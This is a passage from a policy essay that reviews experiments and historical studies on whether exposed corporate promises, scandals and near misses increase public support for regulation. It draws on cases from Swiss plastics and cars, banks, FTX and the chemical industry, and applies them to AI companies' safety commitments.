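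A departure also changes the incentives of the companies that remain. They still bear the cost of restraint that helps protect the departed company from a law, while that company bears none of it. Segerson and Miceli found that such free-riding can prevent an industry from reaching an agreement. But Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that will face a tax unless it meets a joint target, and found that some companies still have an incentive to take part. So one departure need not make the others give up, though they may start to prefer a law that also binds their rival.

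### What happened when people learned that a promise was empty

The closest test of what exposure does to the demand for law is Kolcava's experiment with 2,112 Swiss adults, chosen to be representative of the voting-age population. They took an online survey in late 2019 about one of two industries. Some read about retailers and disposable plastic, and the others about car importers and carbon emissions. Everyone first read an introduction to the policy debate, which mentioned that extensive government measures could be costly for consumers. Kolcava then randomly divided the participants for each industry into three groups:

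- The placebo group read a neutral description of a "motion", a tool that Swiss members of parliament use to propose laws.
- The self-regulation group read about the companies' voluntary efforts. In the retail version, supermarkets called themselves environmental pioneers and promised to cut plastic packaging by at least 12,000 tonnes by the end of 2020, almost 5% of the plastic waste of Swiss households.
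- The greenwashing group read the same text and then an accusation that looked like a magazine article. In the retail version, experts said that disposable paper products were no better for the environment than plastic ones, and the article called companies' green claims frequently "a bold lie".

To make people read carefully, the survey hid the next-page button for 15 or 20 seconds and checked whether they had understood. They then rated their agreement with various statements on a scale of one to seven.

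The accusation damaged the companies' reputation. Participants who read it rated the effectiveness of the voluntary measures 0.68 points lower than the placebo group did. That is about 41% of a standard deviation, a substantial effect for a short text. They also agreed more strongly, by 0.48 points, that protecting the environment was not in the companies' economic interest.

But the participants barely changed their minds about the law. They were asked whether the law should make companies report publicly on what they were doing, and whether it should drastically reduce the use of disposable products or of petrol and diesel cars. The greenwashing group did not differ significantly from the placebo group on either question. People who read the accusation as well as the companies' promises were 0.16 points more in favour of mandatory reporting than people who read only the promises. This difference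 is about 3% of the average score, and it was significant only at the lenient 10% level. Support for reducing use of the products by law did not differ significantly between these two groups.

In Kolcava's experiment, support for reporting was not significantly higher among people who read both the promises and the accusation than in the placebo group, who had heard of neither. Without the placebo group, the small rise in support over people who read only the promises might have looked like a gain from exposure. At best, exposure seems to have undone a small forestalling effect. In the worked example, this would bring the chance of a law back up to 40%, but no higher.

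The averages combine industries with somewhat different results. For cars, the accusation did increase support for mandatory reporting, by 0.24 points over the placebo and 0.27 over the promises alone. It also made people expect a law to cost consumers less. For plastic, support for a law was already high and may have had little room to rise. People who read the accusation against retailers also gave consumers more of the responsibility for plastic waste. Kolcava suggests that people who feel able to deal with a problem through their own shopping may see less need for government action.

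The effects also varied with political views. Among people on the left and those most concerned about the environment, the promises reduced support for government intervention, and the accusation did not raise it above the placebo level. Among people on the right and those less concerned about the environment, the promises raised support slightly but not significantly, and the accusation raised it further, making some of the increases significant. Kolcava treats these patterns as only suggestive, because nobody can randomly assign political views. Still, if such accusations mainly persuade people who usually oppose regulation, they could matter more in a closely divided legislature than the small average effect implies.

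Kolcava concludes that short-run shifts in public opinion are unlikely to discipline companies, though organised pressure, such as petitions and campaigns, may do so. Kolcava also doubts that making companies disclose more would be enough, and recommends targets and deadlines, with binding rules that take effect if companies miss them. In the worked example, a law that followed automatically from an exposed breach would raise the cost of cheating to 10 + 90*d*, so cheating would benefit a company only if the chance of detection was below about 11%. Such a scheme might also be popular. According to the Swiss research programme NRP 73 (2021), which summarised this and related work by the same team, citizens are generally willing to give policymakers strong powers, including early triggers for regulation.

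However, this experiment did not quite test a broken promise. The supermarkets could have replaced every plastic fork with a paper one, as promised, and still been guilty of what the article alleged. People might be angrier at a company that had lied about replacing the forks. The participants also answered right after reading a single article, whereas a real scandal can last for weeks and give politicians time to take it up. The next section covers experiments on news of scandals, which come closer to this situation.

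### Credible promises, and promises that increase support for a law

Other Swiss evidence suggests that people do not accept every promise as a substitute for a law. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2020) reports a survey experiment with 1,564 people, run when a national referendum was planned on how Swiss companies behave in other countries. About 60% supported state intervention to begin with. Self-regulation by companies reduced this support, but only credible initiatives reduced it substantially.

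This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Malhotra and colleagues that modest programmes work well. The two teams may have measured different things, since people can fully believe that a company will keep a promise even when it promises little. If so, the main political effect of a breach may come later, when the company makes its next promise and fewer people believe it. Suppose that in the worked example this second promise lowers the chance of a law only from 40% to 35%. Keeping it would then cost 45, more than the 40 for promising nothing. The company would still gain by making the promise if it could cheat, but much less than it did the first time. None of these experiments followed the same people from one promise to the next, so this remains a conjecture.

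A promise might also make people want a law more. When a company announces that it will buy only cage-free eggs, for example, people who had never thought about hens may decide that there is a problem for the government to solve. In two studies, Dana and Nadler found that announcements of new corporate practices can increase public support for legislation, contrary to the usual view that corporate action makes a law seem unnecessary. The effects depended on people's political orientation. They suggest that legislators could use companies' endorsements to inform the public.

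The two sets of results may be compatible, because they concern different laws. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would make everyone adopt the practice the company had just adopted. Malhotra and colleagues asked about government rules stricter than what the companies were doing. A promise could therefore increase support for codification, which makes a voluntary practice a legal duty, while reducing demand for anything stricter. Kolcava similarly suggests that participants on the right may have seen a law as a minimum standard that follows once companies have acted voluntarily. If this is correct, a law based on a promise is likely to have the same limits as the promise, even if the promise later fails.

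Companies may also want such a law. A company that already takes a costly precaution can gain if the law forces its rivals to take it too. Dana and Nadler mention research suggesting that some companies adopt strict measures for this purpose. The worked example does not cover such companies, because it assumes that a law is always a cost.

### From packaging and cars to AI

Of the environmental findings, the one about breadth is most likely to hold for AI, because the industries are alike in two ways. Advanced AI, like Swiss retailing and car importing, has a few large companies, which makes it easier for them to agree on a joint promise. Ordinary people also cannot check the companies' claims in any of these industries, so they rely on simple signs such as who has signed. However, a promise that covers every American developer may seem less complete if Chinese developers stay out.

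The reaction to exposure could be stronger for AI. People can buy less plastic, but they can't prevent an AI catastrophe by choosing a different chatbot, so they have less reason to rely on their own choices instead of the government. Kolcava expects people to feel less control over harm that arises further back in the supply chain, and proposes testing whether accusations have more effect there. Opinions may also be less settled about AI regulation than about plastic waste. But if most people in a country already want AI regulated, a broken promise may not increase that demand much.

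The cost of restraint is also less stable in AI. A supermarket knows roughly what paper packaging will cost, but the cost of pausing a model's development depends on how close the company's rivals are. If restraint in the worked example came to cost 30 instead of 10, complying would cost 40 and cheating at most 30, so the company would break its promise even if it was certain to be caught. This may partly explain why several AI companies weakened their pledges to pause as competition increased.

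In Glachant's model, a company breaks its agreement when a delay is valuable enough. A year's delay is worth far more to an AI developer than to a car importer, because a year is long enough to train and sell a new generation of models. Glachant thought voluntary agreements could improve on legislation only if the companies do not heavily discount the future.

However, more than one legislature can threaten an AI company with regulation. A company that faces no threat from Congress may still have to worry about California or the European Union, and some AI companies say they want binding rules. Managers who believe their own models are dangerous also benefit from restraint whether or not it influences legislators, which makes a promise easier to keep.

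In the pollution models, a company that breaks its promise causes some extra pollution until a law stops it. The largest difference with the most dangerous AI systems is that the breach could itself cause the catastrophe the promise was meant to prevent, and a law passed afterwards would be too late. The threat of a later law can therefore work only if legislators respond to low-stakes failures, which are also the least likely to make the public demand a law.

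## How a scandal changes public opinion and then the law

A failure that does little harm can still lead to a law if it becomes a scandal. Journalists have to cover it, voters have to want something done, and a politician has to turn that demand into law before voters lose interest. Researchers have tested how scandal news affects voters in careful experiments. They know much less about the later steps, where the evidence comes mostly from case histories and one historical dataset that covers a very long period.

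The political scientist John Kingdon used the term "policy window" for a short period in which a stalled proposal can suddenly pass. Advocates keep their proposals ready and wait for something to make people notice the problem. Thomas Birkland studied such "focusing events" and defined them strictly. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) explains that, under his definition, the events must be sudden and uncommon, and must harm a particular place or community or reveal that worse harm is possible. Policymakers and the public must also learn about them at the same time.

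A broken AI commitment may well reveal that worse harm is possible. But the breach is rarely sudden, and officials who test AI models may know about it months before the public does. Culpepper and colleagues prefer a looser definition that includes corporate scandals. They point out that the 2008 crash drew attention to financial regulation even though Goldman Sachs saw the market falling well before the public did.

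Wrongdoing becomes a scandal only if the public finds out and the media cover it intensively and with disapproval. Opposition politicians often bring political scandals to journalists, but corporate scandals usually have no such sponsor, so journalists have to guess what will outrage people. Culpepper and colleagues therefore expect only shocking revelations to get enough coverage. Small breaches by AI companies, such as publishing a safety report three weeks late, are unlikely to shock people, and so are unlikely to lead to laws in this way.

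### What people want after reading about a scandal

In *Banklash*, Culpepper, Jung and Lee (2024) ran the largest test of how scandal news affects voters. They recruited 27,673 people in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States in early 2020, and about 17,500 took part in the main experiment. Each person read one mock news article. The control group read about the ordinary business of a company such as Office Depot. Most of the others read about a real scandal at a big bank in their country, such as Wells Fargo's predatory treatment of its customers.

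The scandal article had five versions. One covered only the scandal, two added comments from a left-wing or right-wing party, one described how banks had captured their regulators, and one told the story of a victim. Participants then rated six statements, such as that bank executives who take excessive risks should face jail. The researchers combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more support for regulation.

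All five versions raised the score by 0.10 to 0.13 points, or 13 to 17% of a standard deviation. A rise of 0.10 is equivalent to one reader in ten moving up a full point and nobody else moving. The effect is small, but it came from a single article.

The victim's story worked about as well as the other versions. This surprised Lee, who had expected it to work much better (interview with Grossmann, 2026, *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*). The result is mildly encouraging for people who want to publicise breaches with no identifiable victim. However, even the plainest version described a bank mistreating people, so the experiment did not test a scandal without harm.

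The effect was statistically significant in four of the six countries. In Switzerland and the United Kingdom it was positive but not significant, and the differences between countries could have been due to chance. A few months later, the researchers repeated the experiment with different banks and scandals, using only the version about captured regulators. The average effect fell to 0.06, and the effect was significant in the United Kingdom, Australia and France but not in Germany, the United States or Switzerland.

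Switzerland was the only country with no significant effect either time. Culpepper and colleagues suggest this is because the Swiss trust big banks more than people in the other countries do. Kolcava's greenwashing experiment, in which an accusation against companies hardly changed support for a law, also took place in Switzerland. If Swiss voters' opinions are unusually hard to change, Kolcava's result may understate the effect of such accusations in other countries. But trust in banks would not explain a weak reaction to accusations against supermarkets.

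A later experiment by Culpepper, Lee and Shandler is closer to the case of AI because it concerned technology companies. In March 2023, 3,986 people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States read either a neutral business article or one about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had gained access to private data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. The scandal article increased support for regulating technology companies in all four countries, by 0.10 points on a five-point scale in the United Kingdom and by 0.32 in the United States. People on the left and the right reacted about equally. Among centrists and conservatives who read the scandal article, the share who strongly supported regulation rose from 36% before the experiment to 50% afterwards.

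The article also raised people's ratings of how important technology regulation was to them personally by 0.44 points. This may matter more than the change in what they wanted, because politicians can often ignore a demand that voters don't much care about. People also became somewhat more willing to sign petitions, protest or contact their representatives, although the increase was significant only in Germany and the United States. The researchers asked about intentions but did not check whether anyone acted on them.

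Anger seems to explain most of these effects. The article raised support for regulation by about 0.32 points among people who had not been very angry at technology companies, but by only about 0.13 points among those who were already angry. An early scandal in an industry may therefore change more minds than a later one. A weakness of the experiment is that the article also mentioned that Facebook had escaped legal liability, and some readers may have been angrier about this than about the original misuse of data.

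### The same scandal in different news

Participants in these experiments read what the researchers gave them, whereas people normally choose their own news. *Media effects revisited* (2025), by some of the same researchers, shows how much this can matter. The researchers surveyed a panel of Americans about their political views, waited for a big corporate scandal, and then surveyed them again. The scandal turned out to be the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, whom a court later convicted of fraud, had been the second-largest individual donor to the Democratic Party in that year's elections.

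In the weeks after FTX's bankruptcy, 2,036 members of the panel answered the new survey, and 66% of them knew about the scandal. On average, those who knew supported cryptocurrency regulation only slightly more than those who did not. But Democrats who knew about the scandal were more in favour of regulation than Democrats who did not, while Republicans who knew about it were less in favour than other Republicans.

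In March and April 2023 the researchers also ran an experiment with 968 other Americans. Some read a neutral article, and the rest read one about FTX. The researchers compiled the FTX article from coverage in the New York Times, the New York Post and CNN, and presented it without a logo. It increased support for regulation by 0.11 points on average, but this time only Republicans changed their minds.

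| Difference in support for regulation (five-point scale) | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Panel: people who knew about FTX compared with people who did not | +0.19 | −0.21 |
| Experiment: people who read about FTX compared with people who read the neutral article | no effect | +0.23 |

The most likely explanation is that Democrats and Republicans had seen different coverage. The researchers counted words in the coverage and found that the New York Times and MSNBC wrote more about regulation, while the Wall Street Journal and Fox News wrote more about morality. When the researchers asked the panel what had caused the collapse, 41% of Republicans blamed the moral failings of FTX's executives and 14% blamed a lack of regulation, compared with 18% and 31% of Democrats. Right-leaning people who had learned about FTX from left-leaning media were about twice as likely to blame a lack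 of regulation as those who had learned about it from right-leaning media.

The article in the experiment said that unclear regulation had made the fraud easier, which may have been news to many Republicans. Democrats strongly supported regulation before reading it, averaging 4.18 out of 5, so their support could not rise much. The researchers had expected the article to affect both parties equally and came up with these explanations afterwards. The panel results also can't establish cause, because people who follow the news differ from people who don't in ways that statistical adjustments may miss.

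The collapse of FTX did not lead to a rush to regulate cryptocurrency. Prosecutors could charge Bankman-Fried under existing laws, so a legislator could reasonably conclude that those laws worked. According to INET's *Move Fast and Break Everything*, the industry recovered politically in less than three years, culminating in the GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025. In this respect, a broken voluntary commitment may be a better argument for a new law than a fraud is, because if no existing law covers the breach, prosecutors can't respond by charging an executive.

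But a broken commitment can divide people in the same way. If the company's owner is a prominent supporter of one party, its supporters may see the accusation as an attack on their side, and their opponents may be content to blame the owner. This could easily happen with Elon Musk's xAI.

### A politician with a bill

In *Billionaire Backlash* (2026), Culpepper and Lee argue that corporate scandals can defeat business lobbying. Companies usually win fights over regulation because few voters are watching. Many voters resent how much power the companies have, but ordinary polls and elections give them little chance to express it. A scandal turns this resentment into open anger, which hurts politicians who side with the company. Someone still has to have a proposal ready and fight for it, often for years. Culpepper and Lee call such people policy entrepreneurs.

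Their main American example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the largest reform of US financial regulation since the Great Depression. Prospect's *A right good scandal* (2026), a review of the book, describes how the bill stalled in the Senate in April 2010, a year and a half after the crash. Republicans were using the filibuster, which lets a minority of senators block a vote, to get concessions that would weaken the bill.

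Senator Carl Levin, a Democrat, chaired a subcommittee with the power to demand documents, and it had obtained about two million emails from Goldman Sachs. Culpepper told Grossmann that the bank assumed nobody would read them all, but Levin's staff did. They found emails in which employees disparaged investments that the bank was selling to its clients. On 27 April, Levin questioned Goldman executives for 11 hours. When he asked how it felt to learn that employees had called one such investment a "shitty deal", the chief financial officer replied that this was "very unfortunate to have on email".

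The filibuster collapsed within days, and Dodd-Frank became law within three months. Culpepper and Lee think that Republicans stopped the filibuster because they no longer wanted to be seen defending Goldman Sachs, and that no member of Congress had changed their mind about the bill. According to Culpepper, the bill also became much tougher on banks that trade on their own account.

An experiment gives some support to the claim about voters. In 2016, Culpepper and Lee report in *The Art of the Shitty Deal*, they showed people different kinds of coverage of Goldman Sachs. People who read articles that made its chief executive, Lloyd Blankfein, the face of banking felt more negative, wanted regulation more and were more inclined to blame banks for the crisis than a control group. The claim about senators rests on the timing, but senators holding out for concessions might have settled soon anyway.

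The hearing certainly did not create the bill. The crash had done that, and Democrats had already brought it to the Senate. Without Levin, Congress would probably still have passed some financial reform, but later or in a weaker form. The hearing thus did much the same for Dodd-Frank as the elixir deaths did for the 1938 drug law, but without killing anyone. All it needed was embarrassing emails and a chairman who could demand them. (Edward Snowden's leaks helped a stalled European privacy law in a similar way, as the section on online platforms describes.)

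Other scandals have led to little. In 2015, Inside Climate News revealed that Exxon's scientists had made good forecasts of global warming since the late 1970s, while the company spent decades telling the public that the science was uncertain. This deception was at least as serious as Goldman's, but it left no "visible trace on American climate policy", according to the book, as quoted in Prospect.

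Culpepper and Lee explain the difference by distinguishing "hard" issues from "easy" ones. On a hard issue, such as the rules for investment banks, most people know that they don't understand the details, so they are open to persuasion. On an easy issue, people react instinctively, often by following their party. In the United States, climate change had become an easy issue by 2015. When Culpepper and Lee later showed people an article about what Exxon had known, British, French and German readers wanted more climate regulation and cared more about the subject. In the United States, it made only Democrats want more regulation, and readers in neither party cared more about the subject.

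This explanation is useful, but it can't predict much on its own. Cryptocurrency was also a hard issue, and more than 70% of people in the researchers' surveys said they knew little about it, but the FTX scandal still divided them. An issue that is hard when a scandal breaks can become easy within weeks if the parties and their media take sides.

Prospect's reviewer makes the more basic objection that corporate scandals may no longer have this power. The book's most convincing examples are at least ten years old, and since then the media have become more divided and disinformation more common. Culpepper and Lee concede that billionaires can now "sow immediate doubt" about scandals that would once have restrained them.

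The Facebook experiment does not answer this objection. It moved people on the left and right in 2023, but it did so by giving them all the same article, which a divided media system prevents. The FTX study is better evidence, and it mostly supports the reviewer. However, FTX was an unusually partisan case, and the public doesn't clearly associate most companies with a party. The objection also applies mainly to the United States. A scandal in a country with less divided media, or in a state where one party governs, could still produce a law.

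Culpepper expects AI to follow the pattern of Dodd-Frank. In April 2026 he told Grossmann that voters on the left and the right both want AI regulated, but that politicians ignore them out of hope for economic growth and fear of falling behind China. He predicted that a large failure, either of AI safety or of the companies' finances, would make voters' latent anger visible and that "big AI regulation" would follow. The AI incidents later that year, covered in a later section, were an early test of this prediction. Culpepper was describing a large failure, so his prediction gives little reason to expect the same from a missed deadline.

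### Two centuries of scandals and rules

Culpepper and Lee wanted to show what scandals can do rather than what they usually do. Lee acknowledged to Grossmann that the average effect on reform across all scandals might not be very large or very positive.

Hail, Tahoun and Wang (2018), in *Corporate Scandals and Regulation*, searched newspapers, histories and legal records in 26 countries for the years 1800 to 2015, and asked local experts to check the results. They found 2,244 corporate scandals, including false accounts, bribery and investment schemes, and 1,081 new regulations on accounting and investor protection. They counted an event as a scandal only if it caused a public outcry.

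They then used a Granger test to check whether scandals help predict regulation. Regulation tends to come in waves, so a country that has recently passed new rules is likely to pass more. The test therefore measures whether adding past scandals improves a forecast that already accounts for past regulation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries have passed the same number of rules in the last three years, but only one has had scandals. If each has a 15% chance of passing a new rule this year, the scandals tell a forecaster nothing. If the chance is 21% in the country with scandals, then scandals "Granger-cause" regulation. Hail and colleagues fitted an equation of this kind to their data:

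chance of a new rule this year = effect of scandals in the last three years + effect of rules in the last three years + adjustments for the country, its wealth and its inflation.

Scandals predicted new rules, but past rules were a better predictor. A country with at least one scandal in each of the previous three years was about 6 percentage points more likely to introduce a rule than a similar country with none. A country that had introduced rules in each of those years was about 13 points more likely to introduce another.

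They also tested whether regulation predicted later scandals, and found that it did. New rules in each of the previous three years raised the chance of a scandal by about 12 percentage points. If the rules had prevented misconduct, one would expect them to have lowered that chance.

Neither result proves causation. A Granger test shows only that one thing helps to forecast another, and a third may cause both. A stock market boom, for example, may encourage fraud and then end in a crash, which exposes the fraud and leads governments to write rules. The fraud would then come to light before the rules even if the crash was the real reason for them. Hail and colleagues adjusted for financial crises in some versions of the equation and the result held, but other factors could still explain it. The data also do not match particular scandals with particular rules. In Italy, scandals peaked in 1993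 and two new rules followed in 1995, but Italy had also introduced rules between 1990 and 1992. The scandals may have led to the later rules, or the earlier rules may have exposed the scandals.

The second result is even harder to interpret. Companies may respond to a new rule by moving their misconduct to areas it does not cover, in which case regulation fails to reduce wrongdoing. But a rule can also turn accepted behaviour into a scandal. Until 1977, American companies could treat bribes to foreign officials as a cost of doing business. Congress then made such bribery a crime, and the US securities regulator brought more than 50 cases over the next 20 years. The rise in scandals after the new law was a sign that it was working. The same could happen in AI, where a law requiring companies to report incidents would probably increase the number of known incidents.

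Scandals predicted regulation only in some periods and places, which limits what the findings imply about AI companies. The relationship was not significant before 1946 or after 1970, and it appeared in emerging markets but not in developed ones. Scandals have been so common in recent decades that the test may no longer detect the relationship. After 1970, Japan had only eight years without a scandal, and the United Kingdom had six. Even so, the evidence is weakest for developed countries, where most leading AI companies operate.

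The researchers' definition of regulation included self-regulation and other voluntary agreements, as they explain in *Can Regulators Prevent Corporate Scandals?* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. A scandal that led an industry to adopt a new code of conduct could therefore count as one that led to regulation. This is a serious limitation when asking whether failed promises produce laws or only new promises, because the data don't separate the two.

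### Whether laws made after scandals are good laws

Even if scandals do cause laws, those laws may be bad. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, has argued this about finance for two decades. In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, Romano (2014) argues that Congress tends to pass major financial laws in a crisis, when little is known about what went wrong, and therefore adopts "off-the-rack solutions" that often fit the problem badly. Financial markets keep changing, so even a sensible law soon develops flaws, and US checks and balances make it very hard to revise or repeal.

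On this view, rules accumulate with each crisis. Romano proposes a sunset clause, under which a law passed in a crisis would expire unless Congress renewed it. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation* (2013) explains that this would let legislators review the law once people were calmer and legislators knew more about the causes of the crisis.

A scandal can make Congress act quickly. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on corporate governance after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Culpepper, Jung and Lee note that the Republican majority in the House of Representatives had opposed the act only weeks before it passed, and that the scandals changed the majority's position.

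John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, replied that without a crisis there would usually be no law at all. Financial companies are few, rich and well organised, while investors are many and scattered, so reformers can overcome the companies' resistance only after a disaster. When public attention fades, the companies regain their influence and persuade officials to soften the rules. Coffee calls this rise and fall the "regulatory sine curve". If this is right, the renewal vote under a sunset clause would come when the companies are strong again and few voters are paying attention.

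The history of Dodd-Frank fits Coffee's account fairly well. In 2018, Congress and President Trump exempted more banks from some of its requirements. One of those banks, Silicon Valley Bank, collapsed in 2023. Culpepper likewise told Grossmann that governments tend to overreact to a scandal and that companies then slowly weaken the new rules.

The data from Hail and colleagues seem to fit Romano's ratchet better. They found 1,081 new regulations and only 13 clear cases in which a country repealed a rule or substantially loosened it. But officials can also weaken a rule by enforcing it less, which a count of laws and standards would miss. Both accounts may be partly right, since rules could accumulate while regulators enforce them less strictly.

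Neither pattern shows whether the laws are good. *Empirical Foundations of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (Romano 2024) tests whether laws that follow crises differ from other financial laws, and finds that they contain significantly more regulation. However, a law can contain more regulation because the problem was larger. Showing that haste makes laws worse would require comparing how well hasty and unhurried laws worked, preferably for similar problems.

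Some reformers have tried the opposite of a sunset clause. Alastair Mactaggart, a Californian property developer, campaigned for a state privacy law that passed in 2018 after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. When technology companies tried to weaken it, he responded with a ballot measure, which voters approved in 2020. According to Culpepper, legislators can amend the measure only to make it stronger. This protects the law from lobbyists, but it would also make the kind of mistake that worries Romano harder to correct.

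A low-stakes AI failure gives legislators more time than a disaster would to find out what happened, but less pressure to act. They can deal with this by writing the bill before a scandal. Congress had argued over the drug bill for four years before the elixir disaster, and Dodd-Frank was already in the Senate when Levin questioned Goldman Sachs, so neither law was simply a panicked response to the event that cleared the way for it to pass.

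But a ready-made bill can be poorly thought out, and Romano's complaint about off-the-rack solutions applies to bills that advocates prepared for some other problem. In AI, the most detailed ready-made rules are the companies' own safety frameworks. A legislature that has to act quickly after a breach is likely to start from these, whether or not they are adequate.

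## How failure can produce cynicism

News of a scandal usually makes people want somewhat stricter rules, but repeated failures could have the opposite effect. The public may conclude that neither companies nor governments will ever act. Observers may get used to failures when nothing terrible follows. Companies that see a rival drop a promise without consequences may drop their own. "Cynicism" can refer to any of these, but they involve different groups, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

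### Distrust and the demand for rules

*Regulation and Distrust*, by Aghion, Algan and colleagues, found that countries with more distrust also made entrepreneurs go through more steps to open a business. It compared up to 57 countries using the World Values Survey, which asked people in several waves between 1981 and 2003 whether they thought most people could be trusted. Distrust accounted for about a third of the variation between countries in the number of steps. This is nearly the reverse of what we would expect if broken promises made people give up on regulation, because people who distrust both companies and officials should then want less of it.

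Aghion and colleagues explain this with a model in which some people behave well when they go into business, while others pollute or cheat. Citizens who expect to meet mostly the second kind vote to let officials control who may start a business. They do so even if they know the officials take bribes, because uncontrolled businesses would do more damage.

Individuals' answers fit this account. In one survey question, people rated on a ten-point scale whether people should take more responsibility for providing for themselves or the government should take more. People with no confidence at all in major companies scored 0.2 points closer to the government end than similar people in the same country. Having no confidence in civil servants made no significant difference. In a 2006 survey of former communist countries, people who distrusted foreign companies were about 8 percentage points more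 likely than others to say that a planned economy may sometimes be preferable. For people who distrusted the government, the difference was about 3 points.

These effects are modest, and the question about responsibility is as much about welfare as about rules for companies. The link between distrust and regulation disappeared among poor countries. Aghion and colleagues say their evidence is consistent with distrust causing regulation but does not prove it. They also measured a general attitude, which may have little to do with how people react to one company's broken promise. Kolcava's greenwashing experiment did test such a reaction, and losing faith in the companies did not reduce people's support for a law there either.

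People can want a law, however, and still not campaign for it. Saying in a survey that the government should do more takes almost no effort, whereas a campaign takes years, and people who expect it to fail have little reason to join. Researchers could detect this resignation by asking the same people, before and after a breach, whether they trust AI companies, whether they trust the government to regulate them, whether they want rules, and whether the issue would affect their vote. If fewer people said the issue would affect their vote but support for rules did not fall, that would mean people had stopped expecting the rules they still wanted.

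Distrust can also produce more regulation without making it better. The model has a bad equilibrium, a self-sustaining situation in which most people behave badly, citizens demand heavy controls and corrupt officials administer them. The controls are still better than nothing, but people don't benefit from behaving honestly, so trust never recovers. A public that had learned to distrust everyone involved in AI might get many rules but poor enforcement.

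### Getting used to lucky escapes

A near miss is an event that could well have ended in disaster but by chance did not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) found that people who knew of a near miss often took more risk afterwards. In their second experiment, everyone saw the same data on past failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about a near miss, so any difference in the groups' choices was probably due to that paragraph. In another part of the research, students decided each day how to operate a vehicle. They could consult estimates of wheel damage, and their choices affected a payoff.

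*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examines why people so often fail to prepare for hazards they know about, such as hurricanes. Part of its explanation is that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur "illegitimately underestimate the danger" the next time (quoted by the security expert Schneier, 2015, in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*).

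Escaping a disaster can justify a little reassurance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain kind of AI test is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 10% chance of disaster each time, or fairly safe, with a 1% chance. The risk of running it once is then 5.5%. One test without a disaster should lower the estimate for the next to about 5.3%, and ten in a row should lower it to about 3.5%. Someone who stops worrying after one or two escapes is far more reassured than the evidence justifies. If an escape reveals a danger that nobody had thought of, the estimate should go up.

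Low-stakes failures of AI commitments encourage this mistake. Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late and no disaster followed, so an observer might conclude that the timing of such reports doesn't matter. But the episode was a near miss only if the model had a real chance of causing a disaster, which outsiders couldn't judge without the report.

How people describe a near miss can change its effect. Dillon-Merrill (2020), one of the same researchers, distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which people take as a sign that they can withstand the hazard, from "vulnerable" ones, which they take as a sign that disaster nearly struck. People can therefore react differently to the same facts about a risk, and statistics alone may not move them to act. After an AI incident, the company has a reason to say that its safeguards held. Campaigners who want a law need to show that disaster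 nearly struck, using evidence such as a record of how close the system came to doing serious damage.

The people in these experiments were judging a hazard they had to deal with themselves, whereas voters do not decide whether to release a model. The findings probably apply better to AI companies' staff and government testers, who see many small failures and must decide after each one whether to continue. If they get used to these failures, that could do harm even while the public becomes more worried.

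### A promise that polluters could hide behind

Responsible Care, a programme of the American chemical industry, is the best-studied example of how companies behave when nobody enforces their promises. In the 1980s an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and required all its members to take part.

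The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A company could arguably meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by the company's chief executive. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of King and Lenox's research, the association had never expelled a company for failing to meet the requirements.

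Unlike AI companies, American chemical plants had to report their toxic emissions to the government, so King and Lenox could check what the plants did. The data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996.

1. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol.
2. For every sector and year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit.
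3. They took the gap between a plant's actual and expected emissions as its relative performance, and averaged this across each company's plants.
4. They compared how fast members and non-members improved.

Companies were more likely to belong to the programme if they were large, well known or dirty for their sector. From 1990, members improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but non-members' improvement sped up after the programme began, while members continued at about their old pace. One of King and Lenox's interpretations is that membership shielded companies from outside pressure, which shifted to non-members.

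King and Lenox also used a second method, which in effect compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left the programme. The difference was no longer significant, but few companies had joined or left, which provided little data for this comparison. King and Lenox therefore warn against concluding that the programme slowed its members down. They are more confident that it did not speed them up.

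Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, criticised this work for not properly accounting for companies' choice of whether to join. Companies that find it hard to cut pollution might join to get help, which would make the programme look worse than it was. To address this, the paper uses pressures on a company's other plants. If local politics forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has more reason to join the programme, but the pressure does not directly affect its plant in Louisiana. Pollution in Louisiana can then help to show the effect of membership. With data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, the paper too found that members did not reduce their pollution relative to similar plants. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution rose by 7 to 9% relative to non-members', enough to cancel about a year of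 the industry's normal progress.

The programme did help the industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* studied how much an accident at one chemical company harmed the others. This harm grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after the industry set up its self-regulatory institution. The companies thus got some protection from one another's accidents without having to clean up faster than anyone else, much as the forestalling effect would predict.

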